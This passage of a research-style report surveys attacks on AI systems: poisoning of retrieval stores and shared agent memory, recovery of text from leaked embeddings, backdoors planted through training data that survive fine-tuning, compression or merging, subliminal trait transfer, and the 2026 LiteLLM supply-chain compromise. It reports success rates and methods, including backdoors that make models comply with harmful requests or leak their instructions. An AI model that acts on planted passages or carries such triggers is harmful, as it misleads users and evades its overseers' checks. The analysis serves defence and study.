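| Expense form | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Canteen menu | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

If the system fetches two passages, the planted one displaces the booking guide, and the LLM receives two conflicting limits. The planted passage scored below the real policy but above the booking guide, which was the second-best genuine passage at 0.80. More documents about hotel limits might have kept it out, but any number of unrelated documents, such as canteen menus, would not have. The LLM receives only the fetched passages, so it can't check whether the rest of the store contradicts them.

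### Planted passages and chosen questions

Most later work builds on an experiment by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) in *PoisonedRAG*. For each test question, they chose a false answer and added five passages to stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker could not read the store or query the embedding model. The system fetched five passages per question, and the eight LLMs tested gave the false answer 88–99% of the time.

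A planted passage has to rank among the top few search results and then cause the model to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues also tried passages of meaningless characters that an older attack had optimised only for search. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, these passages took 99% of the top five places but produced the false answer just 1% of the time. The main attack succeeded 97% of the time on these questions, whether or not the attacker had full knowledge of the embedding model.

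The 97% figure comes from a test in which the researchers planted five passages and the system fetched five, so nearly everything the LLM read was false. The attack succeeded less often when the system fetched more than five, because the extra passages were genuine.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, ran a harder test with newer models. They planted one passage of at most 100 words per question and used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The attacker again knew nothing about the search system. They compared five ways of writing the passage on three sets of 100 questions:

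| Model | PoisonedRAG, one passage | Most successful of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 41–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 48–60% |

Newer models were no better than GPT-4o at resisting the attacks, and no single attack worked best on all of them. Resistance is difficult partly because these systems are meant to follow retrieved text. A model that rejected every passage that conflicted with its memory could not report a travel policy that had changed last week. The test questions were also about public facts, which the models may have learned in training, whereas they would not have learned a firm's private hotel limit.

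These rates count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much difference this makes. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 responses to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, contained the false answer. An LLM judge found that 35 endorsed it and 9 were unclear. On Natural Questions, 64 contained the false answer and 42 endorsed it.

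Zou and colleagues had compared their own counts with human judgement and found them close, for example 97% against 92% with GPT-4. Both findings can be right, because five false passages leave the model with little that contradicts them, whereas one false passage among genuine ones gives it two answers to discuss.

### Competition from genuine passages

Besides ranking vectors, many search systems cut documents into short chunks before indexing them and use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, fetched 100 candidates for each question and kept the five that the reranker ranked highest. They had trained the reranker only on clean data, yet it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 73% to 35%. Part of the drop came from adding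 the question to every candidate, so that repeating the question gave planted passages no advantage.

The drop was larger with both chunking and reranking. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%. Chunking had split the planted text into fragments that resembled the question much less than the whole text did.

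Each protection often failed against an attacker who had prepared for it. Passages that Yang and colleagues wrote to score well with rerankers succeeded 63% of the time without access to the system's reranker and 72% with access. A single such passage per question, written with access, succeeded 59% of the time on Natural Questions and 32% on MS MARCO, a set of web searches. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who could practise on similar models succeeded 92% of the time. A reranker therefore protects well against someone who copies a published attack, but much less well against someone who adapts it.

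The 88% starting point in the second study also shows the counting problem. In the same test, 33% of responses contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, they total 121%, so at least a fifth of responses contained both answers.

A large document store appears to give only modest protection against planted passages. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one passage per question and got it into the top ten results for 85% of questions in a store of 361,000 passages. In a sampled test built from 21 million passages, the figure was 74%. The planted passages made up only 0.016% of the 21 million, but that is still over 3,000 passages, each aimed at one question.

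A passage that reached the top ten did not always produce a false answer. In the smaller store, the model endorsed the false answer to 58% of the questions, as scored by an LLM judge. When Qian repeated PoisonedRAG with one passage per question and the same judge, the attack succeeded 48% of the time, half the rate in the original experiment.

### Shared agent memory

Some teams of agents share a memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that they search for help with new ones. The agents write these notes themselves, so an attacker may be able to corrupt the store without permission to edit it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which introduces a memory tool, describes three ways false notes can get in. A malicious agent can write them directly. An honest agent can read a malicious web page and save its content as trusted. The third way, which is the hardest to detect, is for an agent to behave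 well until others trust it and then write false notes.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) points out that malicious instructions can outlive the session in which an agent read them, so taking down the original web page doesn't end the attack. False notes are also harder to challenge than claims made in a live conversation. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) observes that the other agents in a conversation can see who made a misleading claim and dispute it. An agent that finds the claim in a note weeks later may not know where it came from.

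Recording each note's source would help but would not catch every error. *Is it my preference?* (2026) studies an attack in which an agent publishes a post that truthfully describes its user's preference. Another user's assistant reads the post and records the preference as belonging to its own user. The post is accurate and its author is correctly identified, so it passes checks on both content and source.

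Most tests of memory poisoning vary the attack or the LLM and keep the memory system the same, according to *MemoryDojo*. They therefore provide little evidence about which memory designs are safer.

### General damage and knowledge of the embedding model

In most experiments on document stores, the attacker chose the target questions in advance. A system whose store contains false passages about 100 questions may answer all others normally, so a routine quality check could easily miss the false passages.

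Attacks on questions in general work differently. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) repeated an older one, which alters text until a particular embedding model ranks it highly. An attacker who had seen none of the users' questions could succeed against Contriever, an open embedding model, with planted passages that made up 0.01% of the store. That would be about 270 passages in the smallest store that Zou and colleagues used. Such text rarely persuades an LLM of anything, so its main harm is probably crowding out genuine evidence. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats that displacement as a failure in its own right.

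The result for Contriever may not hold for other embedding models. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) found it unusually easy to attack, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that resistance to attack varied substantially between newer models. Several of the experiments on chosen questions also used Contriever as their main retriever. This matters less for PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 95–97% of the time on Natural Questions with each of three retrievers.

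Evidence is mixed on whether passages crafted against one embedding model work on others. The HotFlip passages did not transfer. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its attack as transferable, and Qian's passages reached the top ten for 65% of questions on retrievers they had not been optimised for. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) suggests why some attacks transfer better than others. Its passages transferred very well, even to keyword search, because they contained important words from the question. Any good search system will rank a passage highly if it is plainly about the question, whereas a passage that exploits one model's quirks may fail on all others.

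Keeping the embedding model's name secret is a weak defence. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) studies how to identify a system's hidden embedding model by sending it queries. An attacker also doesn't need a copy of the model. *TROPT* (2026) attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small using only its public service, and attacked an open model directly. With ten planted passages, success rates were 72–76%.

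| Study | What the attacker knew | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Nothing about the search system | Chosen questions | False answer 88–99% of the time |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | Nothing about the search system | Chosen questions | False answer 29–91% of the time with GPT-5.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing, or the reranker | Chosen questions | False answer 63% or 72% of the time |
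| Nie and colleagues | Similar models to practise on | Chosen questions | False answer 92% of the time |
| Qian | The embedding model | Chosen questions | In the top ten 85% of the time, endorsed 58% |
| *TROPT* | The embedding model, or its outputs | Chosen questions | Passages retrieved 72–76% of the time |
| *Reproducing HotFlip* | The embedding model | Questions in general | 0.01% of the store enough against Contriever |

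### Tampering with the embedding model and replacing it

An attacker who controls the embedding model can decide which passages the system finds. *DisarmRAG* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes a tampered model and waits for developers to adopt it. The attacker makes a small, localised change to the model so that it retrieves the attacker's instruction for certain questions and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary retraining would shift the vectors of many texts and make normal searches visibly worse. Safe file formats don't prevent this attack, because they block hidden programs but not harmful changes to a model's weights.

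*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to coding assistants. The attacker publishes a tampered model on a site such as Hugging Face, and the model steers requests the attacker has chosen towards code with security flaws.

In both cases, the attacker's text must also be in the store, since an embedding model can only select from what is there. An attacker without access to the store could still use a tampered model to hide genuine documents. Both scenarios start after a developer has adopted the tampered model, so they don't show how often developers do so.

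Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, measured the incompatibility that makes embedding models slow to replace. They took a text's vector from one model and searched for the same text among 8,192 vectors from another. When the two models were built on different types of network, the right text ranked about 4,100th on average, as chance would give. Between three models built on the same type of network, however, the search nearly always found the right text.

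To rebuild its index with a new model, a firm therefore has to re-encode the original texts, which takes computing time and is impossible if the firm kept only the vectors.

Re-encoding also leaves planted passages in the store. The new model gives them new vectors, and passages that are plainly about a question will probably still rank highly for it. Qian's transfer tests included indexes rebuilt with commercial embedding models. A firm whose store and embedding model are both corrupted has to clean the store and replace the model.

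### What a leaked index reveals

Vectors look like meaningless numbers, and a firm might guard them less carefully than its documents. That would be a mistake. Early work recovered only sets of words from them, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). A 2023 method called Vec2Text can recover short texts in full. As *ctELM* (2026) explains, it works by repeated correction:

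1. One model guesses the original text from the vector.
2. The embedding model turns the guess into a vector of its own.
3. A second model compares the two vectors and revises the guess to bring them closer, and the process repeats.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted this method to text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60–80 characters, with 800 in each category. It exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. These rates don't apply directly to a real index because most stored passages are much longer. The rates also exclude near misses, which could reveal a diagnosis even with a few words wrong.

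Attacks of this kind usually need access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors, according to the survey in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Jha and colleagues removed that requirement with vec2vec, which translates vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one. It learns from a collection of vectors from each model, and the two collections come from different texts. Training rewards translations that look like genuine vectors of the known model, return to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the distances between vectors.

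When translating between models built on different types of network, vec2vec picked the right counterpart out of about 8,000 vectors 82–100% of the time on Wikipedia text, the kind used in training, but 1–60% of the time on medical records. This makes it a doubtful way to rescue a specialised index after its embedding model disappears. It could still be useful to a thief, who can tolerate far more errors than a search system can.

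An existing recovery method, given only the translated vectors, revealed some information about up to 80% of emails from the energy company Enron, as judged by an LLM. The recovered texts were garbled but contained names, dates and financial details. The 80% figure is for the most favourable pairs of models and a sample of 50 emails, and a recovered text counted if it revealed anything about the email. The attack did worse at guessing diseases from patient records. When the two models were built on different types of network, at least one of its ten best guesses was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when the attacker had the right embedding model.

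The attack also needs a fairly large index. In one test, the share of correct matches was 92% with a million vectors from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. A small firm's index may therefore be safer from this method. But the older methods work on a single vector if the thief knows the embedding model and can query it.

A firm should therefore treat a leaked index as a leak of the documents, even if the thief doesn't know which embedding model produced it. Switching embedding models afterwards protects only future copies, because the thief keeps the old vectors. A leak does not by itself let anyone change the store, so the answers from the firm's own applications remain as reliable as before.

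### Answers that return as sources

False content can also enter a store without an attacker. A model writes an article containing a false claim, someone publishes it, a search index picks it up, and another model retrieves it as evidence. This loop changes answers without changing any model's weights, unlike training on model outputs. The same loop occurs on a smaller scale in the pipeline that saves its own answers.

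*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), from the search company NAVER, describes two stages of decline. AI-written pages first crowd out other sources, and then low-quality or malicious pages enter the search results. In controlled experiments with malicious pages, a standard keyword ranker let through about 19% of the harmful content, and LLM-based rankers let through less. These help with the second stage but don't restore the variety of sources lost in the first.

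*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated models that retrieve articles they wrote. One such article among the sources could be enough to make the responses collapse, because the model gave it disproportionate weight. A small share of these articles could therefore affect many answers. If a model had written 10% of the relevant articles and the system picked five at random, 41% of the model's answers would draw on at least one article it had written.

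Both studies used controlled tests or simulations, so they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. The simulations also don't show what happens when one model retrieves another's articles, which is more common if many companies' models write for the same web. A model might give less weight to text it didn't write, or it might treat that text much like its own if the two models share a base model.

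## Experiments on models that share a base model or training data

A model made from a base model can inherit its flaws even if they never exchange text. Researchers mostly study this with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. In experiments, backdoors often survive later training, though the share of attacks that still work ranges from 20% to 100%. Separately built models also share weaknesses. When two of them answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer far more often than by chance.

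### Planting a backdoor through training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model, because developers train on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added training documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

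At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text. If 0.0035% had been necessary at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken over 5,000 documents.

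The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

The largest open models now have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the result may not hold at that size. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. The models trained from scratch did not go through the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

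### Survival after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor, and results vary widely. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked the model's standing instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on a news-sorting task. The model sorted news almost as accurately as one made from a clean base (91.6% against 91.7%), so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

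Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write software in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends on how strong it is at the start and how much the new training works against it. An attacker can strengthen the backdoor and reduce this opposition before releasing the model.

| Study | Later training | Attack success afterwards |
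|---|---|---|
| *Malice in Agentland* | Clean agent tasks | Above 90%, and 100% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | News sorting | About 40% |
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary backdoor | Clean software tasks | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, backdoor built to last | Clean software tasks | 74% |

The high rates in the first row fit this explanation, since a quarter to a half of the examples used to plant those backdoors were poisoned. Zhan and colleagues then added a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This did not lower the two rates, which were 20% and 76% afterward.

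Deliberate cleaning works better, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor in a compromised model, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear as well. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 runs. In the rest, the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the defender's behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the planted backdoor brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. All runs used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the cleaned model's internal activity still showed traces of the trigger.

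### Compression and merging

Compressing a model usually means storing each weight with fewer bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tested small models such as image classifiers and found that ordinary backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time at every precision. It also describes backdoors that have almost no effect until the model is compressed.

Backdoors of this second kind have weaknesses in language models. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), planting one lowered the uncompressed model's score on a general knowledge test by 4–7 percentage points, which a strict buyer might notice. The attack also failed with some common compression formats.

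Another way to shrink a model is to delete parts of it. *ToxScreen* (2026) removed half of a model's structure, which cut a backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, a relative drop of about 43%. The model's score on a four-option knowledge test fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost a similar share, about 42%, of its score above chance. A different backdoor, which stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, degraded faster than the model's general ability.

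Developers can merge models that share a base model by combining their weights. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoored model that passed safety tests with or without the trigger. Once merged with a coding model, it misbehaved 92–96% of the time with the trigger, depending on how strongly the developer weighted the merged parts, and less than 2% of the time without the trigger.

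A clean test of the published file is therefore weak evidence that a compressed or merged version is safe. Firms need to test the version they will run, and even that test will miss a backdoor if it never includes the trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's outputs, even if the outputs have no visible connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

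1. They gave a model, the teacher, standing instructions to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. They discarded anything other than correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 answers.
4. They fine-tuned a student on those answers. The student started from the same model as the teacher but without the instructions.
5. They trained a control student on numbers from a model with no such instructions, then asked both students for their favourite animal.

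Students often adopted the teacher's preference, and the effect was generally larger for politicians than for animals. A Qwen student named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely tell apart the two sets of numbers from the animal experiments (it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50), so a filter would have had little to detect.

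Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same model. Their work covered harmful traits as well as preferences, and other kinds of data, such as computer code. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further tasks, though unevenly. In the summary-writing task, a preference for whales almost always passed to the student, but a preference for giraffes never did.

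The effect also depends heavily on the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, though, some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also usually faded if the standing instructions changed after training. One student model named the wolf in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in 13% without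 them.

Calling the effect an "artifact" is too strong, however. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that it is typically absent in full fine-tuning, but they also produced it with penalties that limit how much training changes a model. LoRA is also not rare. Small add-on modules make up about 39% of the open-model family tree described earlier, and many of them are probably LoRA modules.

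### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Mixing in clean data can strengthen a hidden trait instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

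Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together. The student links German mainly with the task, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German teacher, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this as a formula for the share of the trait that appears:

L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

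Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

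The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael was given an obsolete name for an American bird. About 8% of the model's answers to Michael then sounded like those of a 19th-century speaker. When they added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users were given bird names still in use, the share rose to 72%. In a third test, the poison was examples of cheating on tasks under instructions to cheat. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful or hostile answers under those instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%.

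Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered, which seems to contradict this result. But each of their fine-tuning sets already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, because it contained as many refusals of ordinary harmful requests as poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which subliminal learning nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. Their own results suggest that the trigger explains the difference, because removing the names from all examples reduced the German rate to 0%.

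The language experiments used two small models and poisoned data that the researchers made, so they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary training. But they show that a firm cannot establish that a supplier's data set is safe by training a test model on that set alone.

Companies often train one model on the outputs of several others. If one of those models has an unwanted trait and its outputs share a recognisable format or subject, that format or subject could act as the trigger, and the other models' outputs could act as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only with that format or subject, so a general safety test could miss it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such distinguishing features before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

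Choosing a teacher from a different model family should block most subliminal learning, but a student from any family can still learn errors that are visible in the text. In both cases, the student keeps what it learned even after its developer deletes the data, whereas deleting a false document from a retrieval system keeps models from reading it again.

### How often models make the same mistake

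Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar figure for models that failed the same question.

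| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 87% | Not reported |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

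Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two unrelated models could both choose the same plausible one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair with the other 36 models in their study on the same questions. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how well their answers to unrelated prompts compressed together. Pairs with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22.

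Choosing models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One of their tests read the models' judgements from internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both models would then accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, in a same-family pair and 8.2% in a mixed pair. Halving each model's error rate would help much more than mixing families, reducing the same-family figure to 4.2%. The measured difference was smaller than in this example, at 9.8% against 8.9%, and a second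 way of reading the models reversed it.

Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. However, the result rests on just 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would look exactly like shared failures.

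### Attacks that work on several models

One malicious input can work on several models even if they don't share a base model. The planted passages described earlier misled LLMs from different companies, but the HotFlip passages, which exploited quirks of one embedding model, failed on others.

A mix of base models should therefore protect better against inputs that exploit a model's quirks than against plausible lies. It should also limit how many models a backdoor affects, since the trigger for a backdoor planted in one base model works only on models that inherited the backdoor or learned it from the same poisoned data.

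### The monoculture argument

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that shared algorithms can do harm even without a shock like the disease that wipes out a field of identical plants. Suppose two firms are hiring from the same applicants, and a shared algorithm judges them better than either firm could alone. Each firm gains by adopting it, but if both do, their hires can be worse overall. Both firms miss a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates, whereas a second, independent judgement might have caught the mistake.

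In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the argument about shared algorithms to shared components. They proposed that systems with the same training data or base model would tend to fail the same people. Their experiments supported this for training data but gave mixed results for base models.

Kim and colleagues tested the argument with real CVs and 20 LLMs. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used different LLMs, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one LLM, the same quarter would get every interview and the other 75% would get none.

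Critics reply that this leaves out how a job market works. Peng and Garg point out that firms make further offers when their first choices go elsewhere, so about as many people find work, and those with several offers can pick the job they prefer. Kim and colleagues also tested these predictions in simulations, and the results matched them, with applicants getting jobs they liked better when all firms used one LLM. Firms did worst in that case. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies, because those models were more accurate than a random selection, though also more alike. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

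These replies are convincing for hiring, where a job that one applicant loses goes to another, but they apply poorly to attacks on AI systems. If every firm's model accepts the same false invoice, no other firm gains what the victims lose.

### Why one fix does not reach every copy

A shared base model also has an advantage, since one repair can help everyone who uses it. This works best when customers use the model through its provider's service, because every application that uses the current version then gets the correction automatically. If the same applications ran on 20 unrelated models, a flaw that all the models had would need 20 repairs.

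Downloaded copies of a model do not change when the developer publishes a corrected version. Someone has to notice the new release, download it and test it. For a fine-tuned model, they also have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, then compress or merge the result again. The developer often cannot tell them to update. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that third parties routinely compress, repackage and republish open models, so many users have no contact with the original developer. The paper also describes backdoors in the chat template, which formats a conversation as input for the model, and correcting the weights would not remove these backdoors.

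A repair to the base model can fail to get through at each step between that model and the user. If 80% of maintainers at each step rebuild their models, the repair reaches 80% of direct descendants but only 51% of models three steps away. Most open models are direct descendants, which helps, but hobbyists may have abandoned many of them.

Some firms also block updates on purpose by pinning, which means keeping the exact version of a model or software package they use. Pinning protects them if an attacker tampers with the next release, but it keeps a known flaw in place until someone changes the version by hand.

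## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

In March and October 2026, attackers published versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. These are two of the best-documented attacks on a central part of the AI ecosystem. The harm spread through software updates and stolen credentials, and there is no sign that anyone altered a model's answers.

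### Why so many keys and machines depend on LiteLLM

LiteLLM comes as a library that programmers build into an application and as a gateway server that a firm runs for all its applications. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* explains that LiteLLM converts requests for different models into the format OpenAI uses. Firms keep their provider keys in the gateway to manage access and spending in one place.

An intruder can therefore steal all those keys at once. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* points out that an intruder who controls the server can also get the key that decrypts them.

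LiteLLM also ends up on machines whose owners never chose it, because agent frameworks such as CrewAI use it and installation tools fetch a package's dependencies. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages that depend on it directly. Most of these installations come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems install LiteLLM 15–20 million times a week.

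### March: a security scanner infects a gateway

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. In late February, someone stole a powerful access token from Trivy's project on GitHub, a site where developers store code and automate releases. Aqua started replacing its credentials on March 1 but did not replace them all at once. Trend Micro quotes Aqua as later admitting that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

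On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the surviving access to point 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy tool to malicious code. Developers who requested a version by one of those labels then got the attackers' code.

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages new versions, ran Trivy as a security check. According to the security company CloudSEK, the pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. That gave the attackers access to the pipeline's secrets.

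CloudSEK writes that the infected pipeline then published the malicious LiteLLM releases, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly to PyPI, possibly through a maintainer's account. FutureSearch's evidence favours LiteLLM's account, since neither release had a matching entry in the project's GitHub repository.

The attackers uploaded two releases on March 24, 13 minutes apart. The first ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. The second ran it whenever Python started, even during installation, so it could steal from a machine even if nobody had ever used LiteLLM there. Both searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and settings that often contain AI providers' keys.

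The table shows the route as a graph, with one edge per row. "Propagation" here means attackers put malicious code into something others trust. "Automatic installation" means a tool fetched the code without anyone choosing that particular release.

| From | To | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy's GitHub project | Attackers | Credential theft |
| Attackers | Trivy's releases | Propagation |
| Trivy's releases | LiteLLM's build pipeline | Automatic installation |
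| LiteLLM's build pipeline | Attackers | Credential theft |
| Attackers | LiteLLM's releases on PyPI | Propagation |
| LiteLLM's releases | Users' machines, directly or through other packages | Automatic installation |
| Users' machines | Attackers | Credential theft |

The last step can restart the sequence because some users publish software of their own. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen publishing keys to infect more packages, then steal keys from the users of those packages. Such an attack grows if each infected project gives the attackers access to more than one other project on average.

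Datadog Security Labs reports that TeamPCP also compromised Telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after the LiteLLM releases. PyPI traces both compromises to Trivy, so the timing doesn't prove that TeamPCP used keys stolen through LiteLLM to compromise Telnyx.

### How long the March releases were available

LiteLLM reports that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, and most later accounts repeat that figure. FutureSearch reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI, which quarantined the releases, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads.

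PyPI's figures deserve more weight. PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, and if either shorter figure were right, the releases would already have been gone by then. It also counted about 72,000 more downloads than FutureSearch, and those extra downloads need explaining. But neither count gives the number of victims, because one company's build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times in a morning.

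### Who escaped in March

The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or firms that ran its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs. LiteLLM had pinned the versions of the packages in that image, so the image never pulled in the malicious releases. However, the project had not pinned the scanner in its own build pipeline.

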